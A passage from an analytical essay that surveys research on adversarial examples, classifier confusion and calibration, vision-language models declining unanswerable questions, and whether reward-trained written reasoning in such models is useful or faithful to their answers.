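Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these patterns are real. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

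$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

where 𝔼 means the average over pictures. It is robust if this stays true after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. Suppose the first average is 0.1, and an invisible change can lower *y f(x)* by 0.5 for every picture. The feature helps with ordinary photographs, but an attacker can lower the average to −0.4, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

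They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels. For each training picture, they chose a new label and altered the picture very slightly until a standard network gave it that label. They filed the altered picture under the new label, so a picture that any person would call a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these relabeled pictures and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

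The new network classified ordinary photographs well, although the labels it had learned from looked wrong to people. It could not have learned anything about real cats from the tiny alterations if they had been meaningless. The patterns that attackers exploit must therefore include some that help classify ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues write that "a tail" or "ears" are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". An explanation that mentions only ears and tails may therefore leave out other features that helped determine the label. They argue that explanations can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network only if the network is trained differently.

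*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies to researchers who repeated and extended the experiments. One of them, Gabriel Goh, had shown that visible features could leak into the altered pictures. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the new labels are random, the feature is not correlated with them at first. But if the alteration moves the feature by 0.1 towards the value for each picture's new label, a weak correlation appears, and the new network could learn the visible feature from it.

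Ilyas and colleagues had anticipated this problem with a second version of the collection, in which every category always received the same wrong label. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible features of dogs will label normal dogs "cat" too. Networks trained on this version still did well on normal photographs, so they must have relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones.

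Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults in a particular network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, and say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the data alone causes them.

Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from a weaker network's mistakes on unaltered pictures. A weak network might label a horse on a green background "frog", because many frogs appear against green. A new network that trains on this label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it label real frogs. Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one's features. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but reply that copying features helps only if they are useful.

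In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the small size of the alterations shows that the features are invisible to people. Learning from wrong-looking labels doesn't show this by itself, because a classifier could also learn from a visible feature, such as the color green.

As of 2025, researchers had not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the cause may be the way networks store features. A layer of 20 units can represent 100 features if each feature is a pattern of activity across many units. These patterns overlap, so each feature slightly activates others. This causes little trouble on normal pictures, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly change many features so that the overlaps add up, much as small changes to 10,000 pixels do.

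In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features generally made the networks easier to attack, and that training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of this training, and had to measure the overlap indirectly. They think Ilyas and colleagues' new network could learn from the altered pictures because the alterations contained mixtures of useful features.

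On this account, people might have a word for each separate feature, and only the overlaps would be strange. This poses a difficulty for Freiesleben's argument that adversarial examples are evidence of non-human concepts. The features could also still be artefacts, as Buckner suggested.

This evidence slightly weakens Boge's view. A network whose label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" may indeed have lost only a correlation between pixels and labels. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that such correlations can hold in new photographs, so they aren't all accidents of the training set, though that alone doesn't make them concepts.

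### Whether people respond to the same changes

If networks and people used the same features, pictures that fool networks should have some effect on people too. The famous change to the panda can't be used to test this, because it is smaller than one brightness step, so a standard image file can't store it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used larger changes in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. People could see these changes but could still recognise the object when they had time.

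Researchers altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. They then showed 38 people the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and had them choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. This may have been because the changes made the pictures messier, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same changes added upside down. People did better on these than on the adversarial pictures, clearly so for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither of the labels people could choose was right. For example, when an aeroplane had been altered to make networks label it "dog", people chose "dog" more often than chance would predict.

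The changes reduce human accuracy slightly, by less than ten percentage points according to Dujmović and colleagues. Between 57% and 89% of the time, the same kinds of changes fooled two networks that had not been used to design them.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine". Most of their experiments used patterns that other researchers had generated to make a network return a familiar label, such as an orange-yellow blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Participants saw a pattern with two labels and had to guess which one the network had given it. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 98% of them did better than chance.

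People also did better than chance at guessing the network's label when the wrong option was its second-ranked label, and when they had to choose from 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuitions are a good guide to the labels a network will give.

Dujmović and colleagues objected to measuring agreement by the number of people who beat chance. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it once. If everyone guessed at random, about 26% would match it at least twice and 37% exactly once, so roughly 45% would count as agreeing with the network. The table compares this measure with the average share of answers that matched, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

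| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Choice of 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
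| Altered three-dimensional objects | 83% | 60% | 50% |

In the 48-label task, no participant matched the network's label on half or more of the pictures. Participants agreed with the network on an average of 10% of the pictures, about five times the rate expected from guessing, but much of that agreement came from a few pictures. One of these, which the network labelled "chain-link fence", looked like a chain-link fence.

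Dujmović and colleagues suspected that for many other pictures, people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape, so they ran new experiments. In one, all the options fitted the picture about equally well. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network was 28.5%, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% when the same pictures had random alternatives. The network had scored its own label above 99% with all 1,000 labels available.

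The researchers chose those alternatives by their own judgement and meant them to be difficult. But two other results don't depend on the alternatives. When the researchers made their own static-like pictures and asked people to pick the one that matched a label, agreement was at chance, and no single picture did significantly better. When they replaced the pictures in one experiment with others that the same network gave the same labels, agreement fell from well above chance to below it.

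This removes much of the support for Buckner's reply about forced choice, which relied on Zhou and Firestone's result. People who must choose a label sometimes choose the network's, but mostly when the picture looks like what the label names or the alternatives are easy to rule out. So having to choose from a list doesn't explain most of the gap between people and classifiers. People's impressions of a strange picture don't reliably predict what a classifier will call it.

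Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they say that in the hardest cases, such as this one, human eyes may be unable to detect the change. If so, these cases tell us little about how people and networks classify what they do detect. This is plausible for the panda, but it doesn't explain why changing an object's colours or turning it to an unusual angle can also change a network's label, as Dujmović and colleagues point out. People can see those changes and still recognise the object.

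The networks in these three comparisons with people all date from 2019 or earlier, and nearly all learned only from labelled photographs. CLIP's results on shuffled and smoothed pictures suggest that people might be better at predicting the mistakes of newer models, but none of the three studies tested this.

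## Whether a classifier can be confused

When a network labels an altered panda "gibbon", the label alone doesn't show whether the network was confused, because "confused" can mean several things. It can mean that the network mixes up two categories, that it spreads its score over several labels, or that the picture is unlike anything in its training data. It can also mean that the network detects its own uncertainty and acts on it, for instance by declining to answer. Researchers can check each of these separately, and a network is often confused in one sense but not in another.

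### Mix-ups and spread-out scores

Engineers count mix-ups in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier labels 300 test photographs, 100 each of cats, dogs and ships:

| Picture shows | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Dog | 25 | 73 | 2 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 98 |

The correct labels are on the diagonal and add up to 251. The classifier mixes up cats and dogs much more than it mixes up either with ships, and it labels dogs "cat" more often than it labels cats "dog". "The classifier confuses dogs with cats" refers only to the 25 in the second row, a count anyone can verify without looking inside the classifier. But the table totals results over many pictures, so it can't show whether the classifier was confused about one of them.

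Spread does apply to a single picture. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is zero when one label has the whole score and highest when all the labels tie. For the scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the earlier example, it is

$$0.67 \times 0.40 + 0.24 \times 1.43 + 0.09 \times 2.41 \approx 0.83.$$

Entropy is measured here in nats because the logarithms are natural. With three labels, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, which occurs when all three scores are equal. The entropy of these scores is about three quarters of that maximum. Scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of only 0.11.

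A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 for a picture of a dog has mixed up the two, even though it spreads very little probability over other classes. If it gives "cat" 0.67 for a picture of a cat, it has classified the picture correctly despite spreading much more.

Scores spread across several labels can be the best possible output. If six people out of ten call a blurry photograph a cat and four call it a dog, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 describe that disagreement better than 1 and 0. Most methods for correcting scores assume that each picture has one right label, but *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) adjusts the scores to match how human labellers' answers are split. When the picture itself is ambiguous, it seems wrong to call the network confused.

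### High scores for meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a program to make pictures that would get high scores from AlexNet. The program changed pictures at random and kept a changed picture whenever it beat the best score so far for some label. When the program changed pixels independently, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels had a picture that scored at least 99%, but the median score across all labels was about 22%. When the program built pictures out of regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the figure for real photographs.

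The patterned pictures had some connection to their labels. The one for "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. Many repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the score slightly. One would expect this if the network adds up local evidence regardless of how the parts fit together.

One possible remedy is to add a label for such pictures and retrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a network that classifies handwritten digits, but their program could still evolve new pictures that fooled the network after many rounds of retraining.

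Classifiers can also give high scores to parts of real photographs that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) blanked out as many pixels in photographs as they could while keeping the score high. Inception v3, a later version of the network that Ritter and colleagues tested, needed only 9% of the pixels on average to give its label a score of at least 90%. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, these pixels clustered along the borders, although the object is often near the middle. For a pizza, they lay mainly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

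In one study, researchers removed 95% of the pixels from CIFAR-10 pictures. One network labelled 94.8% of the reduced pictures correctly, compared with about 95.2% of the full ones. Four people labelled 19% of the reduced pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The networks' confidence scores were slightly higher on the reduced pictures than on the full ones, whereas most people would presumably become less sure.

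The experiment shows that a few pixels are enough for the network to label a picture, but not that it ignores the other pixels when it has them. Which pixels remain also depends on the search method, and a second network of the same design correctly labelled only 26% of the first one's remnants (the pixels left after the search). Carter and colleagues argue that the remnants still contain real patterns, because new networks trained only on remnants did nearly as well on the remnants of test pictures. This is some evidence for their view, but the search kept the pixels that best supported the first network's label, so the new networks could have inferred that label from the pixels' positions.

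### Pictures far from the training data

The mathematics of ReLU networks explains why high scores can occur far from the training data. If we multiply all the numbers in almost any input by a larger and larger factor, the network's activation pattern eventually stops changing. Each raw score is then a fixed weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, so it changes linearly with the factor. The gaps between the raw scores grow, and because softmax depends only on those gaps, it can give one class a high score.

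Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into a probability of 0.67 for the top label. Multiplying the scores by five raises that probability to 0.993, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99995. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the top probability approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up, as long as no two labels have identical weights.

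The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also ran an experiment. They multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave some label a score of 99.9%, which typically took a factor of about 8. Then they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. The network still gave some label a score above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting pictures.

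The same network also gives high scores to ordinary photographs that fit none of its ten labels. Its top score averaged 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test pictures. Training it to score all ten labels equally on noise, including noise altered to raise the scores, lowered the house-number average to 0.26 without adding errors on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with other labels, the average was 0.764 with or without this training. The method works best on pictures that look least like the training data, which are probably also the ones a person would notice don't fit the labels.

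A picture can be completely unfamiliar to a network without its scores showing it. Fel and colleagues' astronaut may have been such a picture, but we can't tell from the label "shovel", and we couldn't tell from a high score either.

### Whether scores match the error rate

Calibration is the agreement between softmax scores and how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a score of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure the error, they group predictions with similar scores, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose 60 predictions have an average score of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while 40 have an average of 0.6 and 55% are right. The calibration error is

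$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

In 2017, image classifiers' confidence scores typically differed from their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the scores were usually too high. Small networks from the 1990s had been better calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising its scores.

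"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant before softmax. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, this cut the calibration error from 5.5 points to 1.9. Dividing raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 by two, for instance, lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02. The label stays the same, and so does everything the network computed before that step. It would be odd to say that the division made the network more confused about the picture, which is a reason not to treat entropy as a direct measure of confusion.

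Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer networks are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so neural networks can no longer be called overconfident as a general rule. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence scores were too low, with a calibration error of 9.4 points. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 3.8 points.

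When Hekler and colleagues tested networks on degraded pictures, the newer networks' accuracy fell faster than their scores, which narrowed the gap between the two and reduced the calibration error. Temperature scaling improved calibration on ordinary pictures but worsened it for one of the newer networks on badly degraded ones. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own kind of picture.

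A perfectly calibrated classifier may still be unable to detect its own mistakes. A classifier that is right 80% of the time could give every answer a score of 0.8 and be perfectly calibrated, but the score wouldn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Whether vision-language models decline to answer

Vision-language models can output "I can't tell" or write a confidence number next to an answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the written number with the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer. The number was nearly constant in one small model, averaging 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. In most conditions, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher written number than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The word probabilities usually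 ranked such pairs correctly more than 90% of the time.

The evidence for the word probabilities is weaker than it looks. Each condition had only 100 pictures, and the model was 99% accurate on clear ones, so the result for clear pictures rests on a single mistake. Neither signal worked in very dark pictures, where accuracy fell to 22% but the written confidence stayed at 0.87.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about photographs. Half the questions couldn't be answered from the photograph. When the prompt didn't hint that a question might be unanswerable, the eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the three closed models declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the question was answerable, the open models flagged 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models flagged 94.9%. But the models also became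 too cautious, and the closed models accepted only 68.4% of the answerable questions.

He and Chen also examined the numbers inside one small model as it was about to answer. Given a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one, a weighted sum of these numbers distinguished them correctly about 90% of the time, even though the model usually went on to answer the unanswerable questions too. They suspect that training rewards producing an answer so heavily that this signal has little effect. When they trained the model to choose between answering and declining before writing anything else, it chose correctly 86% of the time, up from 57%.

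A model can decline most unanswerable questions without being able to tell them from answerable ones. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that LLaVA declined 97% of unanswerable questions but also labelled almost all the answerable ones unanswerable. Some tests therefore pair a solvable question with a similar unsolvable one. Under what *Dr. No* (2026) calls dual accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers the first and declines the second.

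Many models also write phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck" before they answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) stopped two models just before and just after such phrases and measured their confidence in the answer. Confidence did not drop consistently in either model, as it should have if the words reflected doubt. One model had been trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026), which rewards accurate confidence numbers. It wrote such phrases in 57% of its answers, compared with 22% for the model it came from. Hiding all the written reasoning made confidence go up at the end instead of down. Both models have only about four billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

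### Looking again

In 2018, Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* described an experiment by Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos. They pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and ran the picture through a network that finds and labels objects. The network had labelled a chair correctly before they added the elephant, but afterwards it sometimes labelled the chair "couch" and sometimes missed a row of books or the elephant itself.

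Quanta Magazine contrasts a classifier with a person who briefly glimpses a circle and a square, one red and one blue, and then has to name the square's colour. The person may well mix up the colours, but will probably notice the confusion and ask for another look to check. A plain classifier can't do this, because its calculation goes once from pixels to scores, and repeating it would ordinarily give the same scores. A programmer could add a rule that returns "unsure" whenever the top score is below 0.6, but the rule would miss meaningless pictures that score 0.99.

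Some newer models do re-examine a picture, cropping and enlarging parts of it while working on an answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) credits OpenAI's o3 with popularising this approach. *ZoomLynx* (2026) describes a model that chooses whether to inspect the picture more closely, where to zoom, and when to answer or decline. The model's training examples include its own misplaced crops, with corrections.

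A system like this could notice confusion, if that means having an internal signal that tracks missing evidence and behaving differently because of it. He and Chen found such a signal and used it to decide whether the model answers. Access to earlier images can also help a great deal. *VISTA* (He, 2026) let Claude Opus 5.0 call up earlier images while it played the interactive games of the ARC-AGI-3 test. The model's efficiency score rose from 40.68 to 100, and it finished all 25 public games in 57% fewer actions than first-time human players. These tests used games rather than photographs to label. The system also changed how images reached the model, so second looks may not account for the whole gain.

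A model that zooms in on part of an image has not necessarily noticed that it is confused, since the zoom may make no difference to its answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six crop-and-zoom models on five sets of questions about fine detail. The models produced far more text than when they answered directly, but were little or no more accurate. Most of the zooms had no bearing on the answer or came at the wrong moment, and the benefit was concentrated in a minority of attempts.

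*The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) objects that such models learn where to look by matching patterns, without an explicit account of why a region is informative. This objection seems less damaging, because people usually can't explain why their eyes move where they do, and we still say they take a second look.

Bennett's unity condition separates the cases. The "unsure" rule ties one cue to one response, like the sea creature's tentacles, so describing it as noticing confusion adds nothing. The description adds more if a model zooms in on a blurred sign, answers if the letters are legible, declines if they aren't, and leaves clear pictures alone. Researchers can test this by swapping the enlarged region for an irrelevant one. If the answer stays the same, the second look probably didn't affect it. The same model may pass this test on one picture and fail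 it on the next, so "it noticed that it was confused" may fairly describe some of its answers and not others.

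## Whether reinforcement learning makes a classifier think

Saying that a model noticed its own confusion suggests that it was thinking about the picture. Engineers also use "thinking" for the text that many vision-language models write before an answer, a behavior often learned through reinforcement learning. Whether the word is accurate depends on what it means.

"Thinking" can mean any computation that yields an answer. In that sense every classifier thinks, however it was trained, and so does a pocket calculator. It can also mean going through intermediate steps that improve the answer, as when someone adds up a long bill by keeping a running total. Or it can mean searching through possible futures, as a chess player does when considering a move, the likely reply and the position after that. A network might learn useful intermediate steps or search through reinforcement learning, and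 researchers have looked for both.

### What a reward tells the network

Suppose a network is learning by reward to label textures, and the correct label for a photograph of crumpled cloth is "wrinkled". If the network outputs "pleated", it gets a reward of 0, which shows only that "pleated" was wrong. If it outputs "wrinkled", it gets a reward of 1, whether the answer came from the folds in the cloth, the table underneath or luck. The reward includes no reason for the answer, so it supplies no readable criterion. The correct label in supervised training doesn't supply one either, though it carries more information than a single reward.

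The usual way to train vision-language models by reward is group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and the procedure compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *A* is the advantage. Suppose four attempts end in "wrinkled", "pleated", "pleated" and "woven", and receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The procedure makes the first response more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. "Pleated" and "woven" get the same advantage, although pleats look much more like wrinkles than a weave does.

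The advantage applies to the whole response. If the model wrote two sentences of reasoning before "wrinkled", the procedure reinforces those sentences too, even if the reasoning in them was bad.

A reward can be more informative than this. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) had another model grade each answer from 0 to 10, so that "Dodge Dakota" gets partial credit when the label is "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab". This grade measures how close the answer is to the label, but still doesn't assess the reasons for the answer.

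### Reward with and without written reasoning

In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps a model classify images. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion weights, on four examples per category from eleven image datasets. Two of the datasets, including ImageNet, covered everyday objects, and the others covered pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, satellite photographs and human actions. The model chose its answer from a list of labels in the prompt.

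The experiment compared ordinary supervised training with two kinds of reward training. In the first kind, the prompt asked for a thinking process and an answer in separate marked sections, and the model earned one point for following this format and one for the right label. In the second, the prompt asked for the answer directly, and the model earned a single point only if its entire output matched the label, so any written reasoning would have lost it the point.

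| Accuracy (%) | Average of 11 | Cars | Pets | Satellite photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.2 | 35.8 | 73.9 | 45.7 | 70.8 |
| Supervised | 70.7 | 71.1 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 41.6 |
| Reward, with reasoning | 81.3 | 80.2 | 87.2 | 49.5 | 92.2 |
| Reward, without reasoning | 84.4 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 58.0 | 92.3 |

Answering directly did better than reasoning first on nine collections, tied on aircraft and did slightly worse on pets. (Li and colleagues count ten wins, which includes the tie.)

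The averages exaggerate the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training. Supervised training made the model much worse on ImageNet and on scenes, possibly because the lists of labels in those prompts were very long. Without those two datasets, the averages are 77.1% for supervised training, 79.7% for reinforcement learning with reasoning and 83.2% for reinforcement learning without it. The experiments also used a single random seed, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

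During training with reasoning, the model's responses became shorter in sudden drops, and accuracy rose at the same moments. The reasoning that remained was often a formality. In one case, the thinking section just stated the answer, "The texture in the photo appears to be woven", before the model answered "Woven".

One explanation is that writing before the answer makes it harder to learn from the reward. To test this, Li and colleagues trained models to answer first and explain afterwards, so that the explanation couldn't influence the answer. The table compares the three arrangements on several tasks for the two-billion-weight model and a seven-billion-weight one.

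| Accuracy (%) | Model | Reasoning first | Answer first | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, four collections | 7 billion | 77.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |
| Spatial questions | 2 billion | 70.4 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Spatial questions | 7 billion | 80.4 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| Visual puzzles | 7 billion | 66.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 2 billion | 44.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 7 billion | 64.6 | 62.0 | 59.1 |

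On classification and puzzles, moving the reasoning after the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Part of the harm happens during training, because a model trained to reason still did worse than one trained without reasoning, even when its thinking section was left empty. On visual puzzles, leaving the section empty raised the smaller model's accuracy from 52.5% to 62.9%, compared with 70.9% for the model trained without reasoning.

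Mathematics is the exception, at least for the larger model. It was 5.5 points more accurate when it reasoned before answering, and almost 12 points more accurate on word problems. Emptying the thinking section lowered its overall score from 64.6% to 61.2%. The written steps seem to improve its answers here, so "thinking" is a fair description if it means producing useful intermediate steps. For image classification, the same training mostly produced steps that were unhelpful or harmful.

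Li and colleagues also let the models choose whether to reason. Each model made the same choice throughout each task. The larger one always reasoned on mathematics and never on puzzles, while the smaller one never reasoned on either. This is some evidence that reward can teach a model when reasoning helps, but neither model learned to reason about the difficult pictures and answer the easy ones without reasoning.

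### Repetitions and contrary results

Zhu and colleagues found the same shrinking responses on aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. They then rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning within a set length, and accuracy fell as they moved the permitted range from 0–20 characters to 60–80. They call this the "Cost of Thinking". But 80 characters is about a dozen words, so the experiment compares a phrase with a sentence and doesn't test long, careful reasoning. To check whether the problem was poor reasoning, they had GPT-4o write better reasoning for supervised training, but training on answers alone still worked better.

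In their tests of models without this training, asking for reasoning lowered the average accuracy of all five models they compared by 2 to 6 points. But on pets it raised the accuracy of all five by 2 to 10 points, although their summary reports a loss on every collection. Pets were also the only collection on which Li and colleagues' model did better with reasoning. Written descriptions may be more useful for telling breeds apart than for telling cars apart, but neither study tested this.

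Some researchers now leave out the reasoning by default. In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) rewarded direct answers to four-choice questions about living things. In a model with three billion weights, accuracy at choosing the plant species rose from 39.7% to 44.4%. A stricter score, which covers the answers at every level from kingdom to species, rose from 10.9 to 17.9. Even after training, the model often chose the right species without correctly identifying the larger groups that contain it. People who have the concept of a species can usually identify those groups too.

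He and colleagues also describe Fine-R1, a model that learned to reason from a few examples per category and outperformed several strong models similar to CLIP. Written reasoning can therefore accompany good classification, but showing that the reasoning caused the better results would require comparing Fine-R1 with the same model trained without it.

Other studies are more favourable to reasoning. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) calls the thinking process essential but found that encouraging longer thinking did not always help. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on questions about other people's beliefs, reward training improved language models more when it included reasoning. The benefit plausibly depends on the task. A question about what someone believes may require keeping track of who saw what, and a written record helps with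 that. Telling two car models apart requires visual details that a sentence may leave out.

A model may still reason when its thinking section is turned off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined three language models trained with reinforcement learning in a mode meant to exclude thinking. Their answers came to resemble the text they would have written in thinking mode. A judge found the largest model's answers more thinking-like than its pre-training-run answers 94% of the time. Training also moved that model's internal activity towards thinking mode, by 56% of the original distance between the two modes.

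Li and colleagues' exact-match reward excludes such text because it gives no credit to an answer with extra words. The internal change might still occur in a model that outputs only a label, but an experiment on language models can't show whether it does.

### Whether the written reasoning states the criterion

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a model that writes "the cloth has irregular folds, so the texture is wrinkled" appears to state its decision criterion in plain words. The explanation gives the model's actual criterion only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes.

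Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the conclusion from each thinking section and compare it with the final answer. The conclusion and the answer sometimes disagreed, more often on puzzles than on classification. In one response about a photograph of cloth, the reasoning ruled out nearly every texture on the list, including "pleated" and "wrinkled", but ended with "pleated" as the best description. The final answer was "wrinkled", which was correct. In another response, the reasoning gave a count of two rugs in a living room, but the final answer was one, the correct number.

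When a response's final answer disagreed with the conclusion of its reasoning, the answer was right much more often than the conclusion. The answers must therefore have drawn on something the conclusions left out. One would expect this, because the reward checks only the answer. The count of disagreements may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o was told to treat "spiral" followed by "swirly" as a mismatch, which could be just a change of wording.

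Agreement between the written reasoning and the answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful. "The texture appears to be woven" agrees with the answer "Woven" but gives no criterion for it. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a language model graded the written reasoning for faithfulness and gave it 9.4 and 9.5 out of 10 on two sets of questions. A grader that reads only text can check whether the reasoning fits the question and the answer, but not whether the graded model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

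A better test is to change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with pictures instead of written reasoning. It gave four models 1,200 problems and let them ask for visual aids such as a highlighted object, an auxiliary line or an enlarged region. A separate program drew each requested aid and returned the new picture. In one condition, the models received a plausible but wrong picture instead.

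On problems about three-dimensional scenes, giving the models wrong pictures cut their average accuracy from about 64% to 50%, so they were evidently using the pictures. Across all the problems, accuracy fell by only about 1 to 5 points, depending on the model. Yet each model changed its answers on 33% to 54% of the problems, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

However, correct pictures often didn't help. GPT-5.5 solved 50.2% of the problems with written reasoning alone and 44.6% with the visual aids, partly because the drawing program often carried out requests inaccurately. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model can depend on an intermediate step without benefiting from it. GPT-5.5 therefore used its visual aids in reaching its answers, but if thinking means taking steps that improve the answer, on average the aids didn't count as thinking.

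These were reasoning problems, not image classification, and the same test on a classifier's written rationales might give different results. The test would also leave part of the criterion unread. Suppose changing "irregular folds" to "regular folds" in the rationale reliably changed a model's answer from "wrinkled" to "pleated". People could then read the step from folds to label, but the step from pixels to "irregular folds" would still consist of long sums like those in any other network.

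People's explanations can be wrong too, as in Buckner's examples of choice blindness, so a wrong rationale doesn't prove that a model isn't thinking. But a doctor who relies on the explanation "wrinkled because of the folds" still needs to know whether the folds affected the model's answer.

### Thinking as an action

Models trained on rewards sometimes write intermediate steps even though the steps earn no reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a formal account of when this should happen. "Model-free" means the agent learns from rewards without using a model that predicts the consequences of its actions.

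In their account, an agent can either act on the world or take a thought action, which changes only its internal state. A thought action earns no reward. It also takes a time step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by a number below one, such as 0.9.

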